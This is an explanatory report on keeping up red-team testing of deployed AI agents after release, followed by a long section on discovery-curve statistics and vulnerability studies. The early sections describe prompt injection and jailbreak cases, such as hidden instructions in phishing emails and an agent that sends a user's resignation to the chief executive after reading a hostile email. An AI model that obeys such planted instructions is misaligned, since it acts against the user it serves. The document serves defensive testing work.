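# Sustaining adversarial testing of deployed AI systems over their whole lifetime

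## What is adversarial testing after release?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or break its rules. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the name comes from military war games in which a "red" team played the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In AI, it usually means that people or other AI models try to get a model to do something its developer forbids. Developers do much of this work before release. Adversarial testing after release continues it while the public uses the system, because the system, its connections and its attackers keep changing.

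Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. The agent reads new emails, summarizes them and drafts replies. Before the launch, testers spent a month sending it hostile emails, the developer fixed the problems they found, and the agent passed its final test. OpenAI's browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas does this kind of work for real users. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

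### How a passed test goes out of date

Six months later, the developer replaces the agent's underlying model with a newer one. The new model may be harder to attack overall but more vulnerable to some attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, gives results similar to or better than its predecessor's on every prompt injection test it reports. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes one way an update can create such a weakness. When Anthropic trained a model to recognize hostile instructions in tool results, early snapshots became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. At the company using the agent, some staff let it open their mail through a tool and others copy messages into the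 chat, so a similar update would protect the first group but leave the second more vulnerable.

A model's name is not enough to identify which version a test covered. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI also tested the new version in simulated conversations with adversarial users, where 90.1% of its messages on self-harm were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the version it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI's online experiments showed no matching rise in bad answers, and the company said it would investigate the disparity.

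Next, the company connects the agent to a web browser so that it can follow links in messages. The model is exactly the one that passed, but it now reads pages that anyone can write. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warned that planted instructions are especially dangerous when a model can both reach private data and act for the user. Figures in the same document show how badly a result from one setting can mislead about another. In coding tasks without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.31% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.45% against Claude Mythos 5, which is hardly a difference. In browser tasks the rates were 0.93% and 29.7%. Anyone who had picked between the two models on the coding figures would have had no warning. (With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks worked against either model.)

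A test goes out of date when somebody discovers a new type of attack, even if the agent hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company's automated testing found a new class of attacks on the Atlas agent, which was already in public use. OpenAI responded by retraining the model and strengthening its safeguards. In a demonstration of what the automated attacker could do, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a hostile email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

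OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports another discovery, a class of attacks that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 was just as vulnerable before the discovery, but its earlier scores had not included that attack. Discoveries can also cluster. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and that all four attacks stemmed from one shared flaw.

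A deployed AI system can change without anyone making a mistake, and some changes leave no record. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports on a deployed agent whose performance changed when no release was recorded. The study measured ordinary quality, not resistance to attack, but it gives reason to doubt that a company can wait for a new version number before testing again.

### Flaws, attacks and safeguards

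A bug in the company's mail storage program that let a stranger read other people's messages would be a vulnerability, a defect in ordinary software that an attacker can exploit. An engineer can usually find and rewrite the faulty code. The agent's tendency to treat a sentence inside a message as an order from its user is a flaw, an underlying weakness in an AI system that can produce harmful or unauthorized behavior. This tendency has no faulty line of code to correct. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends "flaw" to cover any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on the system's safety or security. It reserves "incident" for an event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

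An email agent is most directly exposed to prompt injection, in which someone places hostile instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a model's safeguards, and the attacker is normally the user, such as an employee who gets the agent to write a fraudulent letter it ought to refuse. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by who controls the input. Refusing is enough to defeat a jailbreak. But an agent that stopped working at every suspicious email would be safe but useless, so under prompt injection it has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the message.

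A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model itself to refuse, or they can place filters around it that check inputs and outputs. They use similar filters to catch planted instructions. These outer safeguards can make a large difference. When Anthropic attacked its browser agent Claude for Chrome, running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website, Anthropic also found that the standing safety instructions it gives the model there improved the handling of harmful requests. Testing the model alone therefore gives customers only part of the information they need about the product.

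A jailbreak may work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a defined set, and developers search especially hard for these. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for them automatically. People still disagree about what qualifies as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Anyone who plans to pay for jailbreaks should therefore settle in advance what counts as one.

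A successful attack is one attempt that works, and many successful attacks may exploit the same flaw. If forty differently worded emails get an agent to forward a tax file, all for the same reason, the developer has forty successful attacks but only one flaw to fix. A study by He and colleagues showed what can happen when testers confuse the two. The team ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained the model on each tool's successes. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, according to Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, the model retrained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the model retrained on the smaller one failed in 11 of 40. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups.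 The team's partial explanation is that the tools kept rewording a few attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another testing system. A search that focused on whatever had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while a search that kept trying new things succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A tester's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many different problems the tester has found.

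### Who does the testing

A developer's in-house team can see more of a system than outside testers can. OpenAI lets its automated attacker read the Atlas agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But an in-house team looks for the harms it has already imagined. CSET points out that a company's predictions about its model shape which testers it chooses and which scenarios they try, which creates blind spots.

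Automated attack suites can run after every change to a system. Some replay old attacks, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning each attack that testers discover into a test that every new version must pass. Replay catches little besides the return of known flaws, and a fixed set of attacks can become less useful over time. Anthropic dropped a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. Other suites search for new attacks and can now outperform human testers. On a copy of the scenarios from a public competition, OpenAI's GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But these suites search only within the scenarios and goals they are given. *CART* (2026), which presents one such automated tester, cautions that its results describe what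 the tests discovered and do not estimate failure rates in real deployment.

Hired specialists bring knowledge that the developer may lack, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* credits them with finding attacks that automated tools miss because they depend on context or take several steps. However, specialists see only what their contract covers, and only while it lasts. For businesses that run agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends both automated scans, run on a schedule and at every deployment, and human-led exercises at regular intervals.

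Public competitions add more variety than a company could get by hiring testers. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker for Gray Swan Arena, a platform that runs such contests, describes opening models to anyone who wants to attack them, sometimes before release. He is promoting his own platform, but his point about numbers is fair. However, entrants attack scenarios that the organizer built, not the company's email agent with its particular tools and inboxes, and they stop when the contest closes.

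A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports, has no closing date and can cover the product that people use. However, it directs attention only to what its rules reward. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's program defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them. A bounty may also start late. Anthropic was still setting up its bounty for Claude Opus 5 when it published the model's system card. A disclosure program is a published channel and set of rules for reporting problems, with or without payment. It can collect problems that ordinary users run into in situations no tester thought of, if those users know where to report them. Many of the AI flaw researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that the channels existed.

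Government institutes can measure several developers by the same standard. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and a group of developers on the benchmark that Anthropic now reports instead of the old one. It has 28 scenarios, and Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from it, chosen because they transferred well between models. An institute without inspection powers sees only as much of a developer's internal systems as the developer allows, and a shared benchmark cannot cover how each business sets up its agent.

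### What one test can prove

In CSET's account of red teaming, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even a hundred failed attacks prove only that those attacks failed on that day against that configuration. CSET therefore describes results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and warns against reading them as an assurance of safety. For an agent that reads email, no tester can try every case, because the hostile text could be anything.

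Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 shows how easily testing can miss a flaw. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without added safeguards, and with the model reasoning at length before acting, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. At that rate, a tester who tried each scenario only once would have found no successful attacks about four times in five.

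More attempts help less if they are all of the same kind. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could adapt freely over 150 attempts. When the testers confined the attacker to one family of attacks, the model resisted in only 36%, so the broader search had missed weaknesses that a narrower one found. They also cite a study of twelve defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted to the defenses, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

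A one-time test can also overstate the risk. Anthropic let its attacker practice on the same scenarios used in the test, with many tries at each, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported a clean result carefully, saying it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." That wording covers only what the search found, and the value of the result depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

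The company with the email agent therefore has three questions to answer. Will testers and developers eventually find and fix all the agent's flaws, or will updates, new tools and new uses introduce new ones just as fast? How often should the company test again? And how should it pay testers, who may search as thoroughly in a month when they find nothing as in a month when they find ten flaws?

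## How does a discovery curve show what remains?

Suppose the company with the email agent logs every distinct problem that its testers report. If it plots the running total against time, it gets a discovery curve, which usually climbs steeply and then flattens. The slope at any point is the discovery rate, the number of new problems per month. A flattening curve sometimes, but not always, means that the testers have found nearly everything. Software reliability researchers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to find a formula that estimates from the curve how many problems remain, and their models are useful mainly for working out when a flattening curve is misleading.

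### A fixed pool of equally hard problems

The simplest model describes a system that contains N undiscovered problems and never changes. Each problem turns up at the same rate r, whatever happens to the others. If r is 0.1 a month, a problem has roughly a 10% chance of turning up in the next month. Its chance of staying hidden for t months is e^(-rt), because the monthly chances of staying hidden multiply together. By time t, testers will therefore have found on average

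N(1 - e^(-rt))

problems, and N × e^(-rt) will remain undiscovered. The discovery rate is r times the number that remain.

With N = 100 and r = 0.1 a month, testers start by finding 10 problems a month. After a year the rate has fallen to 3.0 a month, and 30 problems are left. In this model the company could work out what remains from the slope alone: if the discovery rate has fallen to 30% of its starting value, so has the number of undiscovered problems. (Whether the developer has properly fixed the other 70 is a separate matter.)

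*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) gives this formula as the average behavior of a 1972 model by Z. Jelinski and P. B. Moranda. The model describes failures in ordinary programs, where an engineer fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure. In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer tried the model on failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected, and its estimates of the remaining faults were poor. For one program, the estimate of remaining faults was zero from the 25th failure onwards, but the program kept failing. For another, the estimated number of faults was infinite for the first 150 failures.

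Part of the trouble is that estimating N requires extrapolating far beyond the data. In this model the discovery rate falls in a straight line as the number of finds rises, and it reaches zero at N, when testers have found everything. A small error in the line's slope can therefore change the estimate a lot. The estimate could be too high or too low, but the model's reliability predictions were too optimistic in almost every data set that Littlewood and Sofer analyzed. They blamed the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate.

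### When some problems are harder to find

Testers will find some of the email agent's flaws on the first afternoon, but others appear only in circumstances that a tester might not encounter for years. *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) challenged the equal-faults assumption and proposed a model in which early fixes help more than later ones.

The usual way to describe unequal problems is to let r follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its shape parameter controls how unequal the rates are. With shape 1 and a mean of 0.1 a month, the share of problems at each rate r is proportional to e^(-10r), so there are more problems at the very low rates than anywhere else. Averaging e^(-rt) over all these rates gives 10/(10 + t). The number of undiscovered problems after t months is then

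100 × 10/(10 + t)

and the discovery rate is 1,000/(10 + t)² a month. As before, the system starts with 100 problems, and testers find them at 10 a month to begin with.

| Months of testing | Equal difficulty: finds per month | Equal difficulty: problems left | Varied difficulty: finds per month | Varied difficulty: problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 55 | 3.9 | 63 |
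| 12 | 3.0 | 30 | 2.1 | 45 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 36 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 22 |

After a year, the discovery rate is lower in the varied system (2.1 a month against 3.0), yet more problems remain (45 against 30). The problems that were easiest to find went first, and those left have an average discovery rate of only 0.045 a month each. A company that still assumed 0.1 would divide 2.1 by 0.1 and conclude that 21 problems remained, less than half the true number. After two years the discovery rates are the same, but the varied system has about three times as many problems left. So a falling discovery rate alone can't show that a system has few problems left.

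Greater inequality in difficulty makes this worse. With a shape of 0.5 and the same starting point, the discovery rate after a year is 1.6 a month and 54 problems remain. With a shape of 4, which is much closer to equal difficulty, the rate is 2.7 a month and 35 problems remain. Of these systems, the one with the largest drop in discovery rate has the most problems left to find.

Varied difficulty also explains the optimism that Littlewood and Sofer noticed. In the shape 1 example, a straight line through the starting rate and the rate after a year reaches zero at 69 problems. That implies 14 more finds, but 45 problems remain.

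Miller cites experiments in which a researcher named Nagel put the same program through 50 separate debugging runs and estimated a rate for each fault. The rates followed a roughly geometric pattern, each a fixed fraction of the one before. There is less support for the gamma distribution, and *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) calls Littlewood's way of assigning the rates rather ad hoc. The exact figures in the table depend on that choice, but any spread of rates with the same average leaves more problems at every later date than if all were equally hard to find.

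Hard-to-find problems matter when a system has attackers. The rates in the model describe how often the company's own testers come across flaws, and somebody with different methods might take a week to find a flaw that those testers would come across once in ten years. For a program that fails only by accident, such problems perhaps don't matter, because users care how often it fails, and Littlewood and Sofer note that one of them had argued that reliability is the only measure of interest.

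### Is the pool finite at all?

Both versions assume a finite number N of flaws to find. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of software vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice. Part of his case rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about how programs behave. The theorem rules out a general method for listing all vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited number of them.

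His account of what counts as a vulnerability makes a fixed N harder to defend. That account, like the definition of an AI flaw that Longpre and colleagues use, depends on somebody's security policy, and policies differ and change. A server that answers queries from anyone on the internet may be working properly in one organization and be vulnerable in another. Similarly, if the company tightens its rules on what the email agent may forward, the number of flaws can go up without any change to the agent.

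A year of reports would not show whether the number of problems is finite. In the shape 1 example, testers have found 100t/(10 + t) problems by month t, and the total can never pass 100. The curve 40 × ln(1 + t/4), an example of a logarithmic model that Musa and K. Okumoto proposed for software failures, also starts at 10 a month but has no upper limit. The two totals differ by less than one problem throughout the first twelve months, but after five years they are 86 and 111. Real reports arrive irregularly, so random variation would completely hide the early difference. Miller concludes more generally that, over a limited period, there is no sharp boundary between data from a finite pool and data from an infinite one.

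### When new problems keep arriving

The email agent also gets new models, tools and uses, and some of these bring new problems, which is called replenishment. Suppose v new problems arrive each month and, for simplicity, all problems are again equally hard to find. Each month testers find r times the number of undiscovered problems. That number stops falling when it reaches v/r, because testers are then finding problems as fast as new ones arrive. From then on, the discovery rate stays at v a month.

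With v = 2 and r = 0.1, the system that started with 100 problems has 44 left after a year and 22 after three years. The number left settles at 20, and testers keep finding two a month. If the company doubles its testing, r rises to 0.2. The discovery rate still settles at two a month, but only 10 problems are undiscovered at any time, and a new one stays hidden for an average of five months instead of ten. In the long run, the number of finds depends on how many problems the developer introduces, so a count of reports doesn't show the smaller backlog and shorter wait that extra testing produces.

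Suppose the new problems vary in difficulty as much as the original ones in the shape 1 example. The discovery rate again approaches two a month, but the backlog never settles. It falls to 52 after 40 months and then climbs, reaching 59 after ten years, because very hard problems arrive faster than testers can find them. Throughout that climb, the discovery rate is just under two a month and looks stable.

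In all of Miller's models, the discovery rate must eventually fall towards zero, even if the pool of problems is infinite. If the rate levels off well above zero and stays there, the likely causes are new problems entering the pool or a change in the search. But a slow decline can look like a plateau for years, so the company would do better to check directly, by keeping a copy of each earlier version and testing each newly found problem on those copies. If an earlier version has the problem too, testers had missed it.

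### What repeat reports reveal

Another approach avoids guessing how difficulty varies, and it uses reports that most people would throw away. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a naturalist who catches animals at random and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The estimate, which Good credits to Alan Turing, is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. Applied to the company's log, the chance that the next report describes a new problem is about

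(problems reported exactly once) / (all reports).

If testers have sent in 200 reports, and 40 problems appear in exactly one report each, the chance is 40/200, or 20%.

This works because each report in the log can be compared with the other 199 as if it had arrived last. For 40 of the 200 reports, no other report describes the same problem. A report picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of describing a problem that the others don't, and the next report to arrive has almost the same chance.

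Let p be the chance that a report concerns a particular problem. The chance that the problem is absent from n reports and appears in the next one is p(1 - p)^n. The chance that it appears in exactly one of n reports is np(1 - p)^(n-1). Dividing the second expression by n gives p(1 - p)^(n-1), which differs from the first only by a factor of 1 - p, and that factor is close to 1 for a rare problem. Adding up over all problems gives Turing's formula, without any assumption about how many problems there are or how their difficulty varies.

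In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the estimate into software testing. He worked with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for misbehavior. He points out that the estimate's reciprocal gives the expected wait, so a 20% chance means about five more reports before the next new problem. He also cites a proof that the mean squared error is less than 1/n, where n is the number of reports. With 200 reports, the typical error is therefore below about seven percentage points, provided the assumptions hold.

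The estimate gives the chance of finding a new problem, but not the number of problems still undiscovered. A 20% chance could come from a single common problem that testers have missed by luck, or from a thousand rare ones. Efron and Thisted (1976) faced the same limit when they asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They could show that he knew at least about 35,000 more, but they could not set an upper bound.

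Turing's formula assumes that every report is an independent draw with fixed odds, which is not true of a search that learns as it goes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their chance of reaching a given error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The estimates are probably also too low when automated attackers learn from their own successes against AI models.

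Finds that come in linked groups have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the 100th test reaches a long stretch of code that no earlier test had entered. The number of code sections seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives 10.21 for a probability that can't exceed 1. They propose counting the tests that contain at least one such section rather than the sections themselves. On real programs, the new estimate's typical error was a fifth of the old estimate's. A company could similarly count a report of a dozen related flaws as one find.

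The formula needs a reasonably large number of single reports, as Good warned, and it covers only what the current search could find. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net, which may not catch species smaller than its mesh. The formula also needs consistent triage, the checking of reports for validity, duplication and severity. If whoever sorts the reports treats forty rewordings of one attack as forty different flaws, the count of single reports rises sharply, and so does the estimate.

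Many logs lack the counts needed for the estimate. Suppose the 200 reports cover 90 problems, 40 of them reported once and 50 reported several times. A program that discards duplicates keeps 90 reports, one for each problem, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next report will be new, whatever the true chance is. Fixing problems quickly also reduces duplicates, because testers can't report a problem again once it is gone. Paying only the first reporter can have the same effect, since testers then have little reason to report a problem they suspect someone else has already reported. To use the estimate, the company would have to log every duplicate with its date and sender, and let testers work for a while on a copy of the agent that nobody is fixing.

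### Time, effort and changes in the search

The curves so far have plotted finds against months, which assumes that every month brings the same amount of testing, and that is rarely true. Suppose the pool of problems is so large that testing doesn't noticeably shrink it, and testers find one problem for every ten hours of work. They put in 100 hours in the first month, but interest fades, and a year later they put in 30. Monthly finds fall from 10 to 3, exactly as they did in the simplest model, even though the pool is practically as full as when they started. Plotted against hours worked, the same finds form a straight line. A growing team can cause the opposite mistake by keeping monthly finds steady while each one takes longer.

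The early reliability models were based on execution time, the time a program spends running, instead of dates, which avoided this problem. The nearest equivalent is hours of work for human testers and attempts or computing time for automated ones. Calendar time still matters because updates and new tools arrive whether or not anybody is testing. The company therefore needs a plot against testing effort to judge depletion and a plot against dates to judge replenishment.

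Data on search effort are scarce. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounty programs and found that discoveries generally declined after launch, but they had no record of the time researchers spent searching. In their simplest regression, each new program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing program, which suggests that some researchers had moved to the new programs. Some of the decline in an older program may therefore come from researchers leaving while many bugs remain.

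How much an hour of searching finds also depends on who is searching. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program, and they recommend recruiting new researchers over trying harder to retain those who have already succeeded. A discovery curve can therefore flatten because the current testers have run out of ideas, then turn upward when someone new joins.

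Tools can change both the number of finds per attempt at the start and how quickly it falls. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) separates these effects by modeling finds per attempt as C × n^(-α), where n is the number of attempts so far, C sets the starting level and α sets the rate of decline. If α is above 1, the total number of finds levels off, and if α is below 1, the total keeps growing as long as the formula holds. The paper uses values from earlier studies, with an α of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing and about 0.4 for people in bounty programs.

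When α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts in the same period yields only about four times as many finds. A more inventive search lowers α, so the rate of finds declines more slowly. A starting rate of six finds a week, the estimate for a typical bounty program, falls to about 1.2 after a year if α is 0.4, but only to 5.1 if α is 0.04. In practice, a new method can make a whole class of hidden problems easy to find at once, as happened when OpenAI's automated attacker found attacks that earlier tests of GPT-5.1 had missed.

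Such jumps are hard to forecast even within a single run. Böhme used ten minutes of fuzzing on an image-processing program to predict how much of its code the fuzzer would have reached after five more minutes. He predicted 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it had adapted its search. Most of his other forecasts for that program were accurate to within a percentage point.

Rewards can change the curve's shape even when the system and the tools stay the same. A higher payment may increase the hours spent searching, or steer searchers from one kind of problem to another. It can also lead them to delay reporting what they find. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposed auction in which the reward rises steadily until somebody reports a bug. A researcher who has found one then earns more by waiting to report it, unless a rival reports it first.

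Littlewood and Sofer warn against expecting any model to perform well when testing procedures change suddenly or new code is added. The company should mark every new team, tool, payment rule and version on its plot. It should also start a new curve at each major change, even though a short curve supports only a rough estimate.

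## Do software vulnerabilities run out?

Researchers have studied this question in ordinary software for more than twenty years, and their records go back much further than any for AI systems. Some records show a declining discovery rate and others show a steady or rising one, but almost none include how hard people were searching.

### Four operating systems with no clear decline

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities was making software measurably safer. If it was, the discovery rate in any one release should fall as the release ages. He took his data from ICAT, a public vulnerability index maintained by a US government institute, and followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release dates to 2003. He treated each release as a separate system so that new code in later versions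 could not add vulnerabilities to the count. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the quarterly counts, and ran a Laplace test, which checks whether events cluster towards the start or the end of a period.

None of the four systems showed a reliable decline, and the counts for Windows NT were so irregular that the exponential fit failed. But failing to find a reliable decline is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The best straight line for Red Hat fell by 0.63 vulnerabilities per quarter, which is steep for a system that averaged about five. Because Red Hat had only 51 vulnerabilities, the margin of error ran from a fall of roughly 1.5 per quarter to a slight rise. Rescorla therefore could not rule out either a constant rate or rapid depletion for Red Hat.

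He also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs by the date when the faulty code first shipped. Of the four yearly groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. The pooled data did show a decline, with half of the vulnerabilities found in about 2.5 years. He regarded that as the best case because his records covered only a few years, so a program released in 2000 could not yet have a five-year-old vulnerability. The decline was slightly slower for severe vulnerabilities alone.

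### When finding a vulnerability helps

Rescorla went on to argue that if the pool hardly shrinks, finding vulnerabilities may do little good. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the vulnerability, and many users take months to install the fix. Let D be the damage that attackers do after publication, S the extra damage if they find the vulnerability first and use it in secret, and p the chance that they would have found it anyway. Publishing costs D for certain. Keeping quiet costs p × (D + S) on average, so publishing reduces the damage only if

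p × (D + S) > D.

For publishing to do more good than harm, p has to be above 83% if secret attacks would add 20% to the damage, and above 50% if they would double it. If the supply of vulnerabilities were practically unlimited, a second person would hardly ever find the same one, so p would be close to zero and publishing would do more harm than good. Rescorla also considered the opposite extreme, in which attackers eventually find everything. Even then, staying silent delays the damage, and economists give later damage less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, secret attacks would have to add about 12% to the damage before publishing did more good than harm.

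He concluded that some of the effort might do more good in faster patching and recovery. He made an exception for research into new types of vulnerability, and noted that the calculation changes if a developer can fix a vulnerability without revealing it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can often do that, since its customers have nothing to install.

The argument depends on p, which Rescorla estimated by assuming that people find vulnerabilities in random order. A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* checked this against Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft had credited someone, Ozment confirmed that 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by at least two people. That is probably an undercount, because Microsoft usually produced a patch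 within three months, which left little time for a second report.

If the same 7.7% chance applied to every three-month period, people would rediscover about 47% of vulnerabilities within two years. This extrapolation is generous because vulnerabilities that are easy to find probably account for most of the early repeats, and the people in Ozment's count were reporting to Microsoft rather than attacking its customers. So p is well above zero, but these figures don't clearly show that it is above the level Rescorla's formula requires.

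### Old code in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter gave a stronger reply in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, because if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They traced each vulnerability through the source code to the version that introduced it, instead of relying on a public index. Their records covered 15 versions over 7.5 years, beginning in May 1998.

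Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62%) had been there from the start. The original code still made up at least 61% of the final version, so it was not obviously worse than later code. Reports of vulnerabilities in it fell slowly, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of these old vulnerabilities, and the true figure is higher if some were still hidden when the study ended.

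Ozment and Schechter blamed Rescorla's result partly on his data. People who report a vulnerability often test only recent versions, so the index made many vulnerabilities look younger than they were. But both Rescorla and Ozment point out that this error exaggerates a decline, so it can't explain why Rescorla failed to find one. The short study period is a better explanation for two of his systems, FreeBSD and Red Hat, on which he had only about three years of data. In OpenBSD, the trend became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year.

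OpenBSD also shows how badly a forecast can go wrong. In his earlier paper, Ozment had fitted models to the system's first 30 months of data, when people had found 39 vulnerabilities in the original code. The two models that fitted best estimated that about 4 or 11 remained. The later study counted 60 more in old code from mid-2000 onwards. (It drew on more databases and started one version later, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

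The second study estimates that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by 2005. That figure comes from the logarithmic model, which puts no upper limit on total finds, so it is hard to know what total the percentage is based on.

Later versions introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities. Version 2.4 added 14 in about 420,000 lines of new or altered code, a density nearly four times that of the original code. It included new encryption software, which may simply have attracted more people looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of search effort, so part of the decline in discoveries in old code could also reflect waning interest.

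### Rising counts in Debian

Twelve years later, *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) looked for the same decline in Debian, a version of Linux that comes with tens of thousands of software packages. It followed one stable release, Wheezy, from May 2013 to November 2017 and found that the number of vulnerabilities per quarter went up.

They also tested whether new versions were the cause, by checking whether vulnerabilities in a new version also affected the old one. When version 7 of the programming language PHP arrived, reports against version 5 rose from about 4 a quarter to about 10. Of the 93 vulnerabilities that people found in version 7 over the next two years, 78 were also in version 5, so the launch had apparently attracted people who found old mistakes while looking for new ones. Java showed a similar pattern. Of the 38 vulnerabilities reported in version 8 of the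 OpenJDK package between June and November 2017, 36 also affected version 7, and 31 affected version 6, which Debian had first included in 2008.

Alexopoulos and colleagues compare finding and fixing vulnerabilities to cutting the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little. Their data fit that picture, but they would also fit a falling number of remaining vulnerabilities and a growing number of people searching for them. The release of PHP 5's successor can't have made PHP 5 itself more than twice as vulnerable. Their Debian study gives good evidence that many old vulnerabilities remained, but it can't show whether their number was falling.

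### Thirty-five bounty programs

Bug bounties show more closely how individual searchers behave. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations, using data from the platform's launch in December 2013 to February 2016. Most of the busiest programs had a burst of discoveries in their first weeks. After that, the typical discovery rate fell roughly in proportion to t^(-0.4), where t is the time since the program's launch.

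That is a very slow decline. When a program has been running ten times as long, its discovery rate is still 10^(-0.4), or about 40%, of what it was. The rate halves when the program has been running 5.7 times as long. The total number of finds grows in proportion to t^0.6, without limit, so running ten times as long yields about four times as many finds. If a program received 100 valid reports in its first year, the formula would predict 52 in the second, 42 in the third and 24 in the tenth.

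No program in the study was close to ten years old, so the ten-year figure is an extrapolation, and so is the absence of an upper limit. The formula also describes a typical program, and some programs differed from it. Twitter's discovery rate stayed almost constant, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. Many of these companies were presumably updating their websites while their programs ran, and the study doesn't separate vulnerabilities in new code from those in old code.

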